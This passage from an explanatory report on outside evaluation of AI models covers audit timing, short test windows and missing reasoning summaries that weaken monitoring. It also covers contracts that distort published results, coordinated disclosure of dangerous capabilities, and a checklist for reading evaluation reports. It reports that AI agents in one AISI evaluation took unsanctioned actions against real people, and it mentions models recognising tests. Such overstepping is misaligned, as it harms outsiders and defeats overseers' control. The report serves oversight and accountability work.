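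Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit can check whether a company followed its procedures, because the records will still exist months later, but it is too infrequent to judge each model before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol, Luna and Cyber within about two months in 2026. An auditor who visited once that year would have examined at least some of them after release. The auditor could still find that a risk owner never signed, or that someone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and the company could correct that before its next release.

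### Why outside reports can mislead

Short test periods are a common problem. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could see its written reasoning for two of them. The short window was one reason Apollo gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it found. AISI also ran short of time when it studied whether people could monitor Astra. It did not finish testing the model as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall.

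Testers can have incomplete access even when they have enough time. Apollo could not see Sol's written reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. In AISI's long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. AISI warned that these gaps could weaken any monitoring system that relied on the summaries. Testers should report such gaps prominently, because readers may otherwise assume the testers looked for a problem and found none.

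Contracts that let a developer block publication can distort the public evidence, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten outsiders test a model and three find a serious problem. If the developer blocks two of those three reports, the public sees one bad result in eight instead of three in ten. A developer should be able to ask for the removal of trade secrets and attack details, but the contract should let the tester publish its conclusions and say that it removed material.

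Payment creates a similar pressure, because an evaluator who depends on a developer for income may soften a report to win the next contract. Public funding reduces that pressure, but a publicly funded evaluator such as AISI still depends on OpenAI for access to models before release. Unpaid firms may also need the developer's goodwill. Irregular publicly thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed, which is reasonable but also shows that OpenAI controls the access. A developer can make its evaluators more independent by agreeing the fee, the tests and the right to publish before anyone sees a result, and by committing upfront to evaluations of several models.

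Secrecy about software flaws is harder to avoid. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, so readers cannot judge how well protected those products were. The developer can show the full record to an outside expert immediately, publish that expert's conclusion, and set a date for releasing the details once fixes are available.

Outside testing also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. During one of its evaluations in July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people. OpenAI says AISI had intended to authorise attacks only on simulated networks. AISI (2026) says it has since done extensive work on its security, isolation and monitoring. A developer should inspect a tester's environment as carefully as its own before handing over a model with safety filters disabled.

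### Warning governments before the public

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maintainer privately, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn of it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models. Developers, independent researchers and others who find such an ability would send evidence to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, such as the agencies responsible for a particular risk, and give them as much time as possible to prepare before the ability became public.

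They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report, and they wanted a lead agency for each type of risk, because nobody was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models. In one of their scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model can hack, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. Under the proposal, the coordinator would have received the evidence that the announcement left out. Operators of power grids and hospitals could then have used those 27 days to install overdue updates and disconnect systems that did not need to be online. Four weeks is not long for a large organisation, which is a reason to report during testing.

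The comparison with software flaws has limits, because a flaw usually has one maintainer who can fix it, while a model that can find many flaws threatens thousands of products at once. Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought that definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear liability might report everything and swamp the coordinator, or they might report nothing if they doubt their legal protection. A government could also use the reports for its own hacking, so the coordinator should probably be separate from the agencies that do it.

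The proposal dates from 2024, when an executive order required some developers to report on their models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a mandatory version would need a new legal basis. Developers can adopt other parts now. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers give independent researchers a clear way to report dangerous abilities, keep a response plan, and build working relationships with government defenders before they need them.

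### Questions to ask of an outside report

- Did the testers examine the model's ability, its safeguards or the company's procedure? A good result on one is not evidence about the others.
- Did they test the version that the developer released, and does the report record the filters, every run and any signs that the model recognised the test?
- How many days did they have, and what did they leave unfinished?
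- Could they see the model's written reasoning and turn off its refusals, and did they have the same access to the older model used for comparison?
- Who wrote the scenarios, and did the testers choose them because they were typical or because they provoked the behaviour?
- What counted as a failure? An attempted attack and a nearly completed one can produce very different rates.
- Who paid, who could delay or change the report, and what did the developer ask the testers to remove?
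- If another test reached the opposite result, does the report explain why?
- Did the person who approved the release read the findings first, and what did the developer change because of them?
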